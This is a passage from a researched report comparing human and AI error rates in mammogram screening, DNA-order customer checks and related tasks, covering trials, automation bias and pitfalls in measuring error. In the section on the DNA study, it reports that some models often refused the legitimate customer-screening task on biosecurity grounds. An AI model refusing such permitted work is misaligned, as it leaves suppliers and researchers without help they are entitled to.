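| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers per woman screened (95% confidence interval 9 to 51%) with 44% fewer readings. They recalled 83 more women than radiologists without AI and found 76 more cancers, so false alarms hardly changed (772 with AI, 765 without). They were better at telling cancers from harmless images, not just more willing to recall women.

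The trial does not establish that AI-supported reading reduces interval cancers, although the rate in the table is lower for the AI group. The rates correspond to about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other, a ratio of 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to call AI-supported reading "non-inferior" if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly met that standard, so a large rise in interval cancers is unlikely. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer that had grown beyond two centimetres or spread locally (38 against 48), but these are descriptive comparisons of small numbers.

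AI helped radiologists find 76 more cancers in MASAI, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. The known total was about 420 in the AI group and 355 in the standard group, although randomisation should have given the two groups similar numbers of women with cancer. Chance may explain some of the gap, but the standard group probably also had dozens of cancers that nobody had found by the end of the follow-up. Some of these would appear at the next screening. Others might never have caused harm, especially in situ cancers, in which the abnormal cells have not spread into surrounding tissue. Finding and treating a harmless cancer is called overdiagnosis, which MASAI did not measure.

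This also affects the miss rates. Based on the published sensitivities, standard double reading missed 26% of cancers and AI-supported reading missed 19.5%. The 26% figure counts only misses that came to light during follow-up. If the standard group really had as many cancers as the AI group, its readers missed about 37%.

MASAI compares radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it. At least one radiologist read every mammogram in both groups, and radiologists made the decisions. The 80.5% sensitivity therefore measures radiologists and AI working together, not the AI alone.

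The trial also changed several things at once. Radiologists in the AI group had a risk score, marks on the images and, for most women, no second reader. Sorting the scans by risk makes cancer more common in the high-risk group. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the possibility that this changes how willing radiologists are to call something suspicious, as it does for baggage screeners. The trial can't separate these effects, but a programme can decide whether to adopt the whole package without separating them.

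### Nearly half a million women in Germany

PRAIM, the German study, was larger but not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened at 12 sites, where 119 radiologists read the mammograms. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the software.

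Two radiologists still read every examination. Each could choose for each examination whether to use Vara's viewer, and the study counted an examination in the AI group if at least one of them did. The viewer tagged the least suspicious examinations, more than half of the total, as "normal" in the worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, the radiologist first read the images without help, and a "safety net" alert appeared only if the radiologist had judged them clear.

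| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Some radiologists used the AI viewer for examinations tagged as normal and switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the new viewer lacked features they wanted for difficult cases, so the AI group had too many easy examinations. The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis plan. After adjusting for the AI's prediction and for which radiologists had read the images, they concluded that AI raised detection by 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8%) without increasing recalls.

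Detection was higher with AI both before and after the adjustment, but the claim about recalls depends on the adjustment. Before it, the AI group had 16% more recalls. Eisemann and colleagues tested their method on a comparison in which AI could have made no difference, and it showed almost none (0.8%). That is reassuring, but MASAI's randomisation protects better against this kind of bias.

It was also less clear that PRAIM's extra cancers were worth finding. After adjustment, radiologists with AI found one more cancer per 1,000 women, of which 0.6 per 1,000 were in situ. The increase in invasive cancers was small enough to be due to chance. In MASAI, 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive. The German team had not yet collected data on interval cancers, so PRAIM has detection rates but no sensitivity or specificity.

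### AI reading alone

Researchers can compare software with a person by running it on old mammograms and checking both sets of decisions against what later happened to the women. Kelly's team, which included researchers from Google, did this with Google's system and 115,973 women whom the British National Health Service (NHS) had screened, mostly in 2015 and 2016. They followed the women's records for 39 months, long enough to include the next screening round.

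| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First human reader | 43.7% | 95.2% | 56.3% | 4.8% |
| AI alone | 54.1% | 94.3% | 45.9% | 5.7% |

For every 1,000 women, the AI flagged about two more with cancer than the first reader did, and about eight more without cancer. It found more cancers partly because it flagged more women, but its d′, the measure of discrimination used for baggage screeners, was also slightly higher (1.7 against 1.5).

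The AI's specificity was non-inferior by the researchers' chosen margin of five percentage points. That margin is generous, because a reader with twice the first reader's false-alarm rate would have met it.

The first reader is also only one part of the human system. After both readers and the panel had finished, the services recalled 4.0% of women and found 8.0 cancers per 1,000. If the AI had replaced them all at this threshold, it would have recalled 6.5% of women, over 60% more, and found 9.3 cancers per 1,000.

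The miss rates of about 50% are higher than MASAI's 20 to 26% mostly because Kelly's team counted every cancer that doctors found within 39 months, including those found at the next screening. Many of these would have been invisible at the first screening.

| When doctors found the cancer | Number of women | Share flagged by the AI at the first screening |
|---|---:|---:|
| At the first screening | 876 | 91.3% |
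| Between screenings | 336 | 25.0% |
| At the next screening | 789 | 25.1% |
| Any of these | 2,001 | 54.1% |

At the same threshold, the same program missed 9% of cancers under one reference standard and 46% under another. The 9% figure counts only cancers that the human process had already found, so under that standard the human process can't miss any. Comparing two products by their published sensitivities can therefore be misleading if only one figure includes interval cancers.

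A software update can bring a program closer to radiologists' readings without making it better at spotting the cancers they missed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports a Norwegian comparison of two versions of the program used in MASAI. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% for the older version. For interval cancers, the share was 44.5%, compared with 45.0% for the older version.

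Human readers and AI also miss different cancers, which is the main argument for combining them. When Kelly's team simulated replacing the second reader with AI, the human and AI together flagged 231 cancers that the two humans had missed, and missed 40 that the humans had found. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a panel would have reviewed many of the extra cases and might have dismissed some.

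An error rate measured on old scans may not hold in a clinic. Kelly's team later ran the AI at 12 London sites without letting its output influence anyone's care. At the threshold chosen from the older data, it would have recalled 11.3% of women in one service and 12.3% in the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The scanners, the women and the readers' habits had changed in the intervening eight years. In the earlier data, the AI's recall rate was already higher on images from a newer model of scanner, at 10.9% compared with 6.3% for the older model. After two weeks the researchers raised the threshold, which lowered the AI's recall rates to 6.7% and 10%.

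Results also differ widely between studies. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, combines results for AI alone using the "area under the curve", the chance that a program rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy scan. The average is about 0.89, but the reviewers would expect anything from 0.73 to 0.96 in a new setting. A score of 0.96 would be excellent, but a screening programme couldn't rely on AI that scored 0.73.

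A Spanish study went further than MASAI by letting software clear low-risk scans without a radiologist reading them. It included 31,301 women, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Cancer.fr's *Dépistage, diagnostic, pronostic* (2026) reports that radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, but recalls rose by 14.8%, too much to count as non-inferior. The detection rate leaves out any cancers in the scans that nobody read, so data on interval cancers would be needed to show how many were missed.

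A British trial called EDITH is about to begin recruiting, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix*. It will test whether AI can replace the second reader, with 700,000 women at 30 sites (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*).

### When the suggestion is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement or other evidence. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured it by asking 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast images, with help from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The researchers had in fact chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were correct, to build the radiologists' trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

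| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher. The very experienced radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average, yet they gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The 45.5% is a rough figure because there were only five of them.

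The experiment apparently had no condition in which the radiologists read without suggestions, so it doesn't show how much wrong suggestions lowered accuracy. Part of the gap between 80% and 20% may exist because correct suggestions raised the first figure. A wrong BI-RADS category also doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer, since two neighbouring categories can lead to the same decision about recall.

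Two smaller experiments did include unaided reading. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes one in which ten NHS readers examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had failed to mark, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, apparently because the absence of a mark reassured them. Their miss rate therefore rose from 29% to 61%, close to the 65% that THERP's formula for high dependence would give.

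The other experiment, in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, used brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans with false AI alarms as clean when they read them without the AI, but only 23% when they saw the alarms. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones. Experience protected readers better here than in Dratsch's experiment, though there were only nine readers.

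Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice misled physicians about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

### Does it happen in routine screening?

The trials don't measure automation bias directly. If wrong AI output misled radiologists in MASAI, the trial's results already include those errors, and radiologists with AI still found more cancers without raising more false alarms. But radiologists may have missed some cancers because of a low risk score. To count these, researchers would need to know what the same radiologist would have decided without the score.

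Dratsch's experiment shows that wrong suggestions can sway radiologists, but not how often this happens at work. As Sánchez points out, 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far more than clinical systems produce, and the radiologists knew that no patient's care depended on their answers.

PRAIM offers some indirect evidence that radiologists do not simply obey the software. Its radiologists rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 safety-net alerts they saw. The 1,077 alerts they accepted led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, so the panel stopped about half of the accepted alerts before they became recalls. It probably also helped that the radiologists had to commit to an opinion before the alert appeared.

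The "normal" tags are more worrying, because they may have led some radiologists to look less carefully. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with this tag, compared with 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. In the AI group they found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged examinations, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the group without AI they found 25 among 107,164, or 2.3 per 10,000.

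This is weak evidence, because there were just 45 of these cancers, a difference of this size could be chance, and the radiologists had chosen which examinations to read with AI. Even if the whole difference were real, it would amount to about 16 missed cancers in the AI group, far fewer than the 204 found after safety-net alerts. Eisemann and colleagues plan to follow the women for two to three years, which should show how many cancers were in examinations tagged normal and how many were in examinations where radiologists rejected an alert.

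## Checking customers who order synthetic DNA

Laboratories buy synthetic DNA by sending a supplier the sequence they want. A few orders match a "sequence of concern", meaning genetic code that could help someone build a dangerous pathogen. Many suppliers use software to find these matches, and staff then have to work out whether the customer has a legitimate need for the DNA, as vaccine and diagnostics researchers often do. In June 2025, for example, NIST, the US standards institute, ordered DNA to use in tests for mpox and related viruses. The supplier flagged the order because it contained some smallpox sequence, and NIST had to go through follow-up screening.

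Checking customers is similar to the clerk's work, because staff compare what customers tell them with a list of requirements and with public records. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) compares four policies issued in 2024. Under all four, suppliers should verify every customer's identity and, for sequences of concern, also check the customer's institution and the intended use.

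A British estimate cited in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of checking the customer behind a flagged order at £73, compared with £0.53 for checking the sequence. Acelas calls the customer check self-contained and repetitive in *AI to screen DNA orders*, a funding proposal for the project, and says that one flagged order can take trained staff several hours.

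When the study came out in July 2026, no jurisdiction explicitly required suppliers to screen their customers. On 5 November the White House issued a policy requiring researchers with federal life-science funding to buy from suppliers that screen customers. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* notes that it does not cover privately funded buyers.

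### Five checks on 41 customers

Acelas's team built profiles of 41 real researchers, whom they found through publications, patents and news articles, and gave each an invented order for a sequence of concern. Thirty-four had a record of work on such sequences, including seven at institutions on the US government's list of restricted organisations. The remaining seven were life scientists known for work on other sequences.

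People and language models then carried out the same five checks on each customer:

- Does the customer currently work at the institution they named?
- Is it a genuine life-science organisation?
- Does the customer's email domain belong to it?
- Is the customer or the institution on a sanctions or export-control list?
- Has either of them done work related to the ordered sequence?

For each of the first four checks, the screener chose "flag", "no flag" or "undetermined". The screener could also choose "flag" if they failed to find the information. For the last check, the screener only had to list relevant work.

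The researchers tested three commercial models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4) and two open-source ones (MiniMax M2 and GLM 4.6). They ran each model with web search alone and again with extra database tools, making ten configurations. They left out several others, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, because these often refused the task on biosecurity grounds. A supplier could not use a model that refuses, even if it were otherwise accurate.

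Two of the paper's authors were the human screeners. One had spent over a year developing tools and standards for this kind of screening, and the other builds compliance software for DNA suppliers. Each checked 20 or 21 customers, and a check took almost 16 minutes on average.

### What counted as a pass

*AI-Assisted Customer Screening for DNA Synthesis Orders* (2026), a summary of the preprint, gives the widely quoted result that the best model passed 90% of the tests and the human screeners 80%. Most of the tests were not about decisions on customers, so these figures do not show that people made twice as many wrong decisions as the model.

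The researchers graded the screening of each customer with 15 pass-or-fail tests. Four covered whether the screener had correctly decided whether to flag. Ten covered the sources, with two tests for each of the five checks. One was whether the cited sources were independent and had editorial oversight, and the other was whether they supported what the screener had written. The last of the 15 was whether the screener had found work at least as relevant as the item that had led the researchers to the customer.

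| | Human screeners | Gemini 2.5 Pro with extra tools |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct flag decisions | 89.0% | 90.2% |
| Sources and relevant work | about 76% | about 90% |
| All tests | 79.7% | 89.8% |
| Minutes per customer | 15.6 | 2.5 |
| Cost per customer | $14.04 | $1.18 |

The second row follows from the other two pass rates. Nearly all of the model's advantage came from finding and citing evidence. Each of the 41 customers had four checks, for a total of 164 flag decisions. Going by the percentages, the model got 148 right and the people got 146. That difference is far too small to mean anything, because with this many customers the study could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 10 to 14 percentage points.

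A screener who correctly confirmed a customer's job but cited only LinkedIn would pass the flag test and fail the source test, because LinkedIn did not count as an acceptable source. The human screeners also sometimes skipped the remaining checks once they had found the institution on a sanctions list. This was a sensible way to save time, but every blank answer was marked as a failure. The screeners had seen the criteria but not the exact scoring rules, whereas the researchers had repeatedly rewritten the models' prompts after reviewing the models' output on ten practice profiles.

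The grading was not fully independent either. The lead author graded the flag decisions, knowing which screener had made them. Another language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded everything else. When the lead author regraded 135 of its judgements without seeing its answers, the two agreed on 83%, compared with the 63% that the paper says chance would produce. (These figures give a Cohen's kappa, or agreement corrected for chance, of about 0.54, although the paper reports 0.63.) If the model was wrong on half of the remaining 17%, and its errors mostly favoured one side, they could create or hide much of a 14-point gap in source quality. The model might give higher grades to the way language models write. Bias towards Google's own model can't be the whole explanation, because the other companies' models also beat the human screeners on these measures.

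### When more tools made the search worse

The extra tools gave the models direct access to the US restricted-party list, Europe PMC (a database of scientific articles) and ORCID (a register of researchers and their publications). Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 89.8% of the tests with these tools, the best result of the ten configurations, and 83.7% without them, the worst.

The tools modestly improved results on the first four checks and helped most with sanctions. Governments tend to publish sanctions lists as files or through database interfaces, which an ordinary web search may not reach.

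The tools made the models worse at finding relevant work. Models that had them ran fewer web searches, apparently because the academic databases had already given them plenty of results. Europe PMC and ORCID contain mostly academic publications, so these models were more likely to miss patents and news articles. Results worsened mainly for customers from industry, whom the researchers had selected through patents and news articles, and changed little for academics. A supplier with many small biotech customers would probably need to instruct the model to search the web even when the databases have returned something.

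### Why error rates differed between countries

European customers had the highest pass rates, possibly because English-language websites and Europe PMC document them better. Errors were more common for Chinese customers on two of the checks.

When checking email domains, the models failed to raise a required flag for 15% of Chinese customers, compared with under 5% of customers elsewhere. The scoring rules required a flag for any personal email address, but some reputable researchers in China use one, and the models often didn't flag them. The 15% is a share of all Chinese customers, including those who needed no flag, so the miss rate among those who needed one is higher.

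Sanctions checks on Chinese customers were "undetermined" in 7.5% of cases. Some institutions are on one country's list but not another's. The supplier has to decide in advance which list applies, according to the law where it operates, because a screener can't settle that by searching further.

The email errors may not really have been errors. The customers were genuine researchers, and a more experienced screener might also have seen nothing suspicious. Carter and colleagues heard from suppliers that legitimate researchers in parts of sub-Saharan Africa often use personal addresses even when they work at a well-established university. A strict rule would flag many of these researchers, but a loose one would make the email check nearly useless. Carter and colleagues suggest that standards should specify what a supplier has to verify but accept different evidence in different countries.

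The models also did badly on the affiliations of American customers, with 10% missed flags and 10% false flags. But there were only six Americans, so ten configurations made 60 decisions about them. Each 10% is six decisions, and all six missed flags could have come from one customer who was hard to check.

### How people and models went wrong

The researchers sorted a random sample of 126 wrong flag decisions by cause. The table gives each cause's share of the errors in its column.

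| Cause | People | Models with extra tools | Models with web search only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Applied a rule differently from the answer key | 35% | 39% | 42% |
| Did not find information that other screeners found | 35% | 35% | 17% |
| Gave no answer, or an incomplete or badly formatted one | 18% | 20% | 23% |
| Case with no clear right answer | 12% | 6% | 15% |
| Misread a source | 0% | 0% | 2% |

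The human column contains only 17 errors, some of them from unfinished answers that the researchers recorded after five minutes, so it can't support fine comparisons. But people and models seem to have made broadly similar kinds of errors.

About a fifth of the models' errors were missing answers, which occur because a language model, unlike ordinary classification software, can stop early or ignore the requested format. A supplier could easily catch most of these with a program that rejects any report with an empty field. The most common cause of error, misapplied rules, also looks fixable, since a few recurring situations, such as personal email addresses, produced most of those errors. Acelas and colleagues expect clearer instructions to help both people and models.

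Around 15% of responses contained some factual inaccuracy, but misread sources almost never led to a wrong flag. Most of the inaccuracies were evidently too minor to affect the decision.

### Comparing the screeners with the clerk

The human screeners failed about 20% of all the tests, which is twice the miss rate of about 10% that THERP and HEART gave for the clerk and 40 times TESEO's 0.5%. The 20% happens to equal THERP's value for checking without written materials, but these screeners had written instructions. Many of their failures were also for citing poor sources, such as LinkedIn, which none of the three methods predicts.

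The flag decisions are a fairer comparison. People got 18 of the 164 wrong (11%). An error probability of 0.1 predicts about 16 errors, and 0.005 predicts about one. This appears to support THERP and HEART and to be strong evidence against TESEO.

However, the 11% error rate includes false flags and wrong "undetermined" answers as well as missed features, whereas the clerk's estimates cover only missed features. Seven customers came from restricted institutions and eight had no institutional email address, so perhaps 15 of the 164 decisions called for a flag. The 18 errors could include all 15 of those decisions or none of them, so the human miss rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

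The screeners also had a harder job than the clerk. A disqualifying feature is plainly visible on the clerk's order, but the screeners had to find one on the internet. If the sampled errors are typical, failed searches caused about a third of the 18 errors, and without them the error rate would be about 7%. THERP's checking values don't cover failed searches.

Other differences probably made the screeners look better than ordinary staff. They were specialists who knew somebody would grade their answers, and they could spend half an hour on a customer. Problems were also far more common than in a supplier's normal work, and the baggage and mammogram experiments suggest that people miss more when targets are rare.

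The error rate also depends on whether decisions or customers are counted. The 18 wrong decisions could have involved as few as five customers or as many as 18, so between 12% and 44% of customers had at least one error. A supplier cares about whether it handles the whole order correctly, which may depend on all of the checks.

### A dollar's worth of human review

Screening a customer with Gemini costs $1.18, of which $0.10 is for the model and $1.08 is for a person to read its report and decide what to do with the order. At the study's wage of $54 an hour, $1.08 pays for 72 seconds of that person's time. The $14.04 per customer for human screeners pays for 15.6 minutes at the same wage.

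The researchers included the cost of this final decision but did not measure its accuracy. A reviewer can notice in 72 seconds that a report contradicts itself, but is unlikely to discover a job change that the model missed, so the reviewer's errors would depend strongly on the model's. A more careful review of five minutes would bring the total to $4.60 per customer, still only about a third of the cost of manual screening. Neither total includes writing to the customer for more documents, so the saving is probably only a modest part of the £73 for a flagged order.

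Acelas and colleagues recommend that suppliers try AI for gathering information but leave people to decide whether to ship an order, reject it or ask for more evidence. They consider the models' error rates too high for security decisions and want future standards to set acceptable rates of missed and false flags. Every profile in their test started from a researcher whose work the team could find online, so the test provides little evidence about customers who set out to deceive, or about students and technicians with hardly any public record.

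All five models were available before November 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones, which would probably do better on searches and formatting. Even with these models, a supplier has to write rules for which sanctions list applies and whether a personal email address should count against a customer before anyone can measure an error rate on those questions. The researchers propose next testing the software at DNA suppliers, comparing it with trained staff on real customers.

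## Why human and machine error rates are hard to compare

Researchers have measured both people and software in all four kinds of screening work, but they counted different things as errors and used different answer keys.

| | Airport baggage | Research abstracts | Mammograms | DNA customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as an error | Passing a test image of a prohibited item | Excluding a relevant study or keeping an irrelevant one | Clearing a woman with cancer or recalling one without | Giving the wrong answer to a check |
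| Unit | One bag | One abstract | One woman's examination | One of four checks on one customer |
| Reference standard | The system's record of where it added a test image | Usually the studies left after a full reading | Cancers that doctors found at screening or later | The researchers' own answers |
| Prevalence | 1 to 4% | 5.5% at one research centre, about a third in one test | 0.5 to 0.7% found at screening, 1.7% within 39 months | Perhaps 9% of checks |
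| People tested | Officers on normal shifts | Researchers, students and assistants | Radiologists in routine screening | Two specialists |
| Software tested | Explosives detectors | Classifiers and language models | Commercial and research AI, alone or with radiologists | Five language models |

A 10% error rate in one column is not equivalent to 10% in another. Even within a column, people and software may have done different tasks. Airport officers, for example, look for guns and knives as well as explosives.

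### Errors per what?

A technologist normally plans a heart MRI, choosing the angle and settings for each set of images. Glessgen, Crowe and colleagues (2025), in *Automated vs manual cardiac MRI planning*, compared this with AI software that plans the whole examination. Their hospital in Geneva alternated between the two methods each week. A supervising radiologist checked the images as they appeared and recorded any planning errors.

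| | Manual | Automated | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Examinations | 38 | 44 | |
| Errors | 43 | 20 | |
| Errors per examination | 1.13 | 0.45 | 2.5 |
| Examinations with at least one error | 55% | 30% | 1.9 |
| Errors per examination, leaving out forgotten views | 0.89 | 0.45 | 2.0 |

The ratios of 2.5 and 1.9 are both correct. They differ because faulty manual examinations had about two errors on average, while faulty automated ones had about 1.5. A hospital estimating how many images it will have to repeat needs the number of errors per examination, while a patient hoping for a scan without repeats needs the share of examinations with an error. Neither measure is a human error probability (HEP) for a single planning step, and 1.13 cannot be a probability because it is greater than 1.

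The technologists forgot to image nine required views. The study counted this error only for manual planning, because the software works through a fixed list. That is an advantage of the software, but a tick-box checklist might provide much of it. For the most common error, choosing the wrong angle, the difference between the groups was small enough to be due to chance.

The radiologists who recorded the errors could also see which method was in use. Two readers who later graded the main views without knowing the method gave the two methods almost the same average score, 2.81 out of 3 for manual planning and 2.87 for automated. Some of the researchers worked for Siemens Healthineers, which makes the software.

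If a job has several steps, a small error rate per step can become a large one per job. With n steps, each with an independent error probability p, the chance of at least one error is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The people who checked DNA suppliers' customers made the wrong decision in 11% of checks. With four checks per customer and independent errors, they would make at least one error for 37% of customers. A supplier that compared this 37% with a program's error rate per check would greatly underestimate how accurate its staff are relative to the program.

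### When targets are rare

The overall error rate depends on prevalence as well as on how good the screener is:

Overall error rate = prevalence × miss rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate

Suppose 10 of 1,000 items are targets. A reviewer who misses one target and wrongly flags 1% of the other items is wrong on about 1.1% of all items. Software that flags nothing is wrong on 1.0%, so it has the lower error rate even though it misses every target.

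If 100 of the 1,000 items were targets, the same reviewer would be wrong on 1.9% of items and the same software on 10%. The reviewer's error rate would then be about a fifth of the software's, instead of slightly higher.

Error rates measured where targets are common may not apply where they are rare, even if misses and false alarms are reported separately. Software with a fixed threshold has the same two rates in both settings as long as the targets are equally hard to spot, but people miss a larger share of targets when they are rare. In Evans and colleagues' experiment, radiologists missed 12% of cancers when half the mammograms showed one, but 30% in routine work, where cancer is rare. A program that missed 20% in both settings would miss more cancers than the radiologists in the laboratory and fewer in the clinic. It might still not be more accurate overall in the clinic, because people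 usually raise fewer false alarms when targets are rare.

### Setting the threshold

Much screening software gives each item a score and flags those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces the miss rate and raises the false-alarm rate, so the miss rate alone is a poor measure of how good the software is.

Suppose a person misses 20% of targets and flags 5% of harmless items, while a program misses 10% and flags 11.4%. The two are equally good at telling targets from harmless items, assuming the scores for each kind of item follow bell curves of equal width. The program looks better if only misses are counted because its threshold for flagging an item is lower. If its operator raised the threshold until it flagged 5% of harmless items, it would miss about 20% of targets.

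Researchers can make the comparison fair by setting the software's threshold so that its false-alarm rate equals the person's, then comparing miss rates. They should choose the threshold on one set of items and test it on another, because a threshold fitted to the test items makes the software look better than it is. Matching the rates is harder with a language model that only answers "include" or "exclude", since the main way to move its threshold is to change the prompt.

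Alternatively, researchers can state how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. With 10 targets in 1,000 items, the program in the example makes one miss instead of two, but about 113 false alarms instead of 50. The program is the better choice only if a miss is more than about 63 times as bad as a false alarm. With 100 targets in 1,000, that threshold falls to about six. An airport might accept 63 extra bag searches to find one more bomb, but a review team might not read 63 extra papers to find one more study.

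Comparing the harm caused by human and machine errors is more useful for a decision, but people may disagree about how harmful each error is. Comparing the two at equal false-alarm rates avoids that disagreement, though the result may apply only at that rate. A program that does better than a person when both flag 5% of harmless items may do worse when both flag 1%.

### Test conditions

Human scores can change with the conditions of the test. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with 960 pairs of images and questions from ten standard tests of AI vision. People answered 67% of questions correctly when they saw each image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards. They answered 81% correctly when they read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked.

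The researchers gave the same questions to 20 AI models. Thirteen did better than the people who had only glimpsed the images, but only six of those also did better than the people who had time to search. Whether the other seven were better than people depended on how long the people had to look. A baggage officer who spends four seconds on an image works in conditions between the two.

On one test of spotting tiny details in large pictures, the published human score is 99%. Kang's participants scored at most 61% on a sample of its questions, probably because they could not zoom in. They chose between two answers, so guessing would have given 50%. Kang's team also examined 101 papers that introduced tests of this kind. Fifty-two gave no human score, and only one stated a time limit for the people it tested.

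People and models can also be prepared differently for a task. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people often get instructions and practice trials, while models get no examples. In the DNA study, however, only the models had practice runs.

Tests also differ from ordinary work. Researchers usually test people who are rested and know that someone is scoring them. At work, people get tired and hurried. Busy baggage screeners missed twice as many test images after half an hour. Software does not get tired, but researchers often test it on data similar to its developers' data, and in use it has to handle new scanners, customers and wording. The mammogram program that Kelly and colleagues tried in London would have recalled about twice as many women as expected if they had not changed its threshold.

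New wording can also affect language models. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as "agents", which carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as web browsers and databases. Most still performed well when the researchers made tools fail or changed the format of the data. But many did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, which a test with one carefully chosen prompt would not reveal.

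Laboratory tests therefore probably flatter both people and software. There is no general reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

### Running the same model twice

If a program misses 17% of targets, two runs will both miss about 3% (0.17 × 0.17) only if they fail independently. GPT-5.4's two runs did not fail independently in the gaze review by Figalová and colleagues. Both runs missed the same 40 of the 316 relevant studies, whereas independent runs would have both missed about nine.

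Two programs can have the same 10% error rate on a single run but benefit differently from repeated runs. If a program always fails on the same 10% of items, running it again won't reduce its error rate. If it has an independent 10% chance of failing on each item in each run, taking the majority answer from three runs cuts its error rate to 2.8%.

Researchers often measure shared failures with an error correlation, which is 0 if the failures are unrelated and 1 if they always occur on the same items. For two checkers with the same miss rate, THERP's levels of dependence correspond to correlations of 0.05 (low), 0.14 (moderate) and 0.5 (high). The correlation between the two GPT-5.4 runs was 0.68 on the relevant studies, and the correlation between GPT-5.4 and the four human assistants was about 0.22.

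With N checkers and an average error correlation of r, the group is worth roughly this many independent checkers:

N ÷ [1 + (N − 1) × r]

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) applied this formula to copies of a small language model that bet against one another on the answers to questions about common misconceptions. The copies' error correlation was 0.70, so ten of them were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. At this correlation, the formula gives no more than 1.43, however many copies are added. The market of ten copies was right 68% of the time, no better than one copy working alone (70%).

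Training that teaches models to give preferred answers seems to be part of the cause. In one family of small models, this training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. More randomness in the answers lowered the correlation, but too much also made the models less accurate. Combining different models worked better, with a correlation of 0.40.

Different models still share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The nine were equivalent to only 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges, depending on the set of questions. In one set of 1,000 pairs, all nine were wrong on 51, and when they all agreed they were wrong 9% of the time. Their majority vote was worse than the best single model on two of the three sets and at most slightly better on the third.

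People scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure, which suggests that their errors are more varied. However, the comparison favours people because the answer key was the majority vote of 100 people, so most of them could never be wrong on the same question. The nine models could all be wrong together.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Kohli reports that this happened 60% of the time on some tests of more than 350 models. According to Begin and colleagues, the overlap increased with the models' ability, so more accurate models may not be better at catching one another's mistakes.

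High agreement between models doesn't show that they make the same errors. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) reports that models screening abstracts had an average agreement score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. But most abstracts in a review are easy to exclude, so two models could get a high score by agreeing on those, even if they disagreed on every hard one.

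### Minor and serious mistakes

An error rate counts every mistake equally, even though some are much more serious than others. In the heart MRI study, the radiologist caught the planning errors immediately, which usually meant repeating some images, and all 82 examinations were usable. A missed cancer or bomb is much worse. Severity can vary almost as much within one job, where failing to tick a box and deleting a customer database can each count as one failed task.

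THERP analysts leave out errors that would not make the system fail, as Bell and Swain did with most of the errors in their control-room example.

For AI agents, Rabanser and colleagues multiply the probability of breaking a rule by the average severity of the violations, scored from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a serious one. An agent that breaks a minor rule on 4% of tasks therefore gets the same result, 0.01, as one that breaks a serious rule on 1% of tasks, though many companies would accept only the first. The researchers leave this measure out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a small risk of catastrophe.

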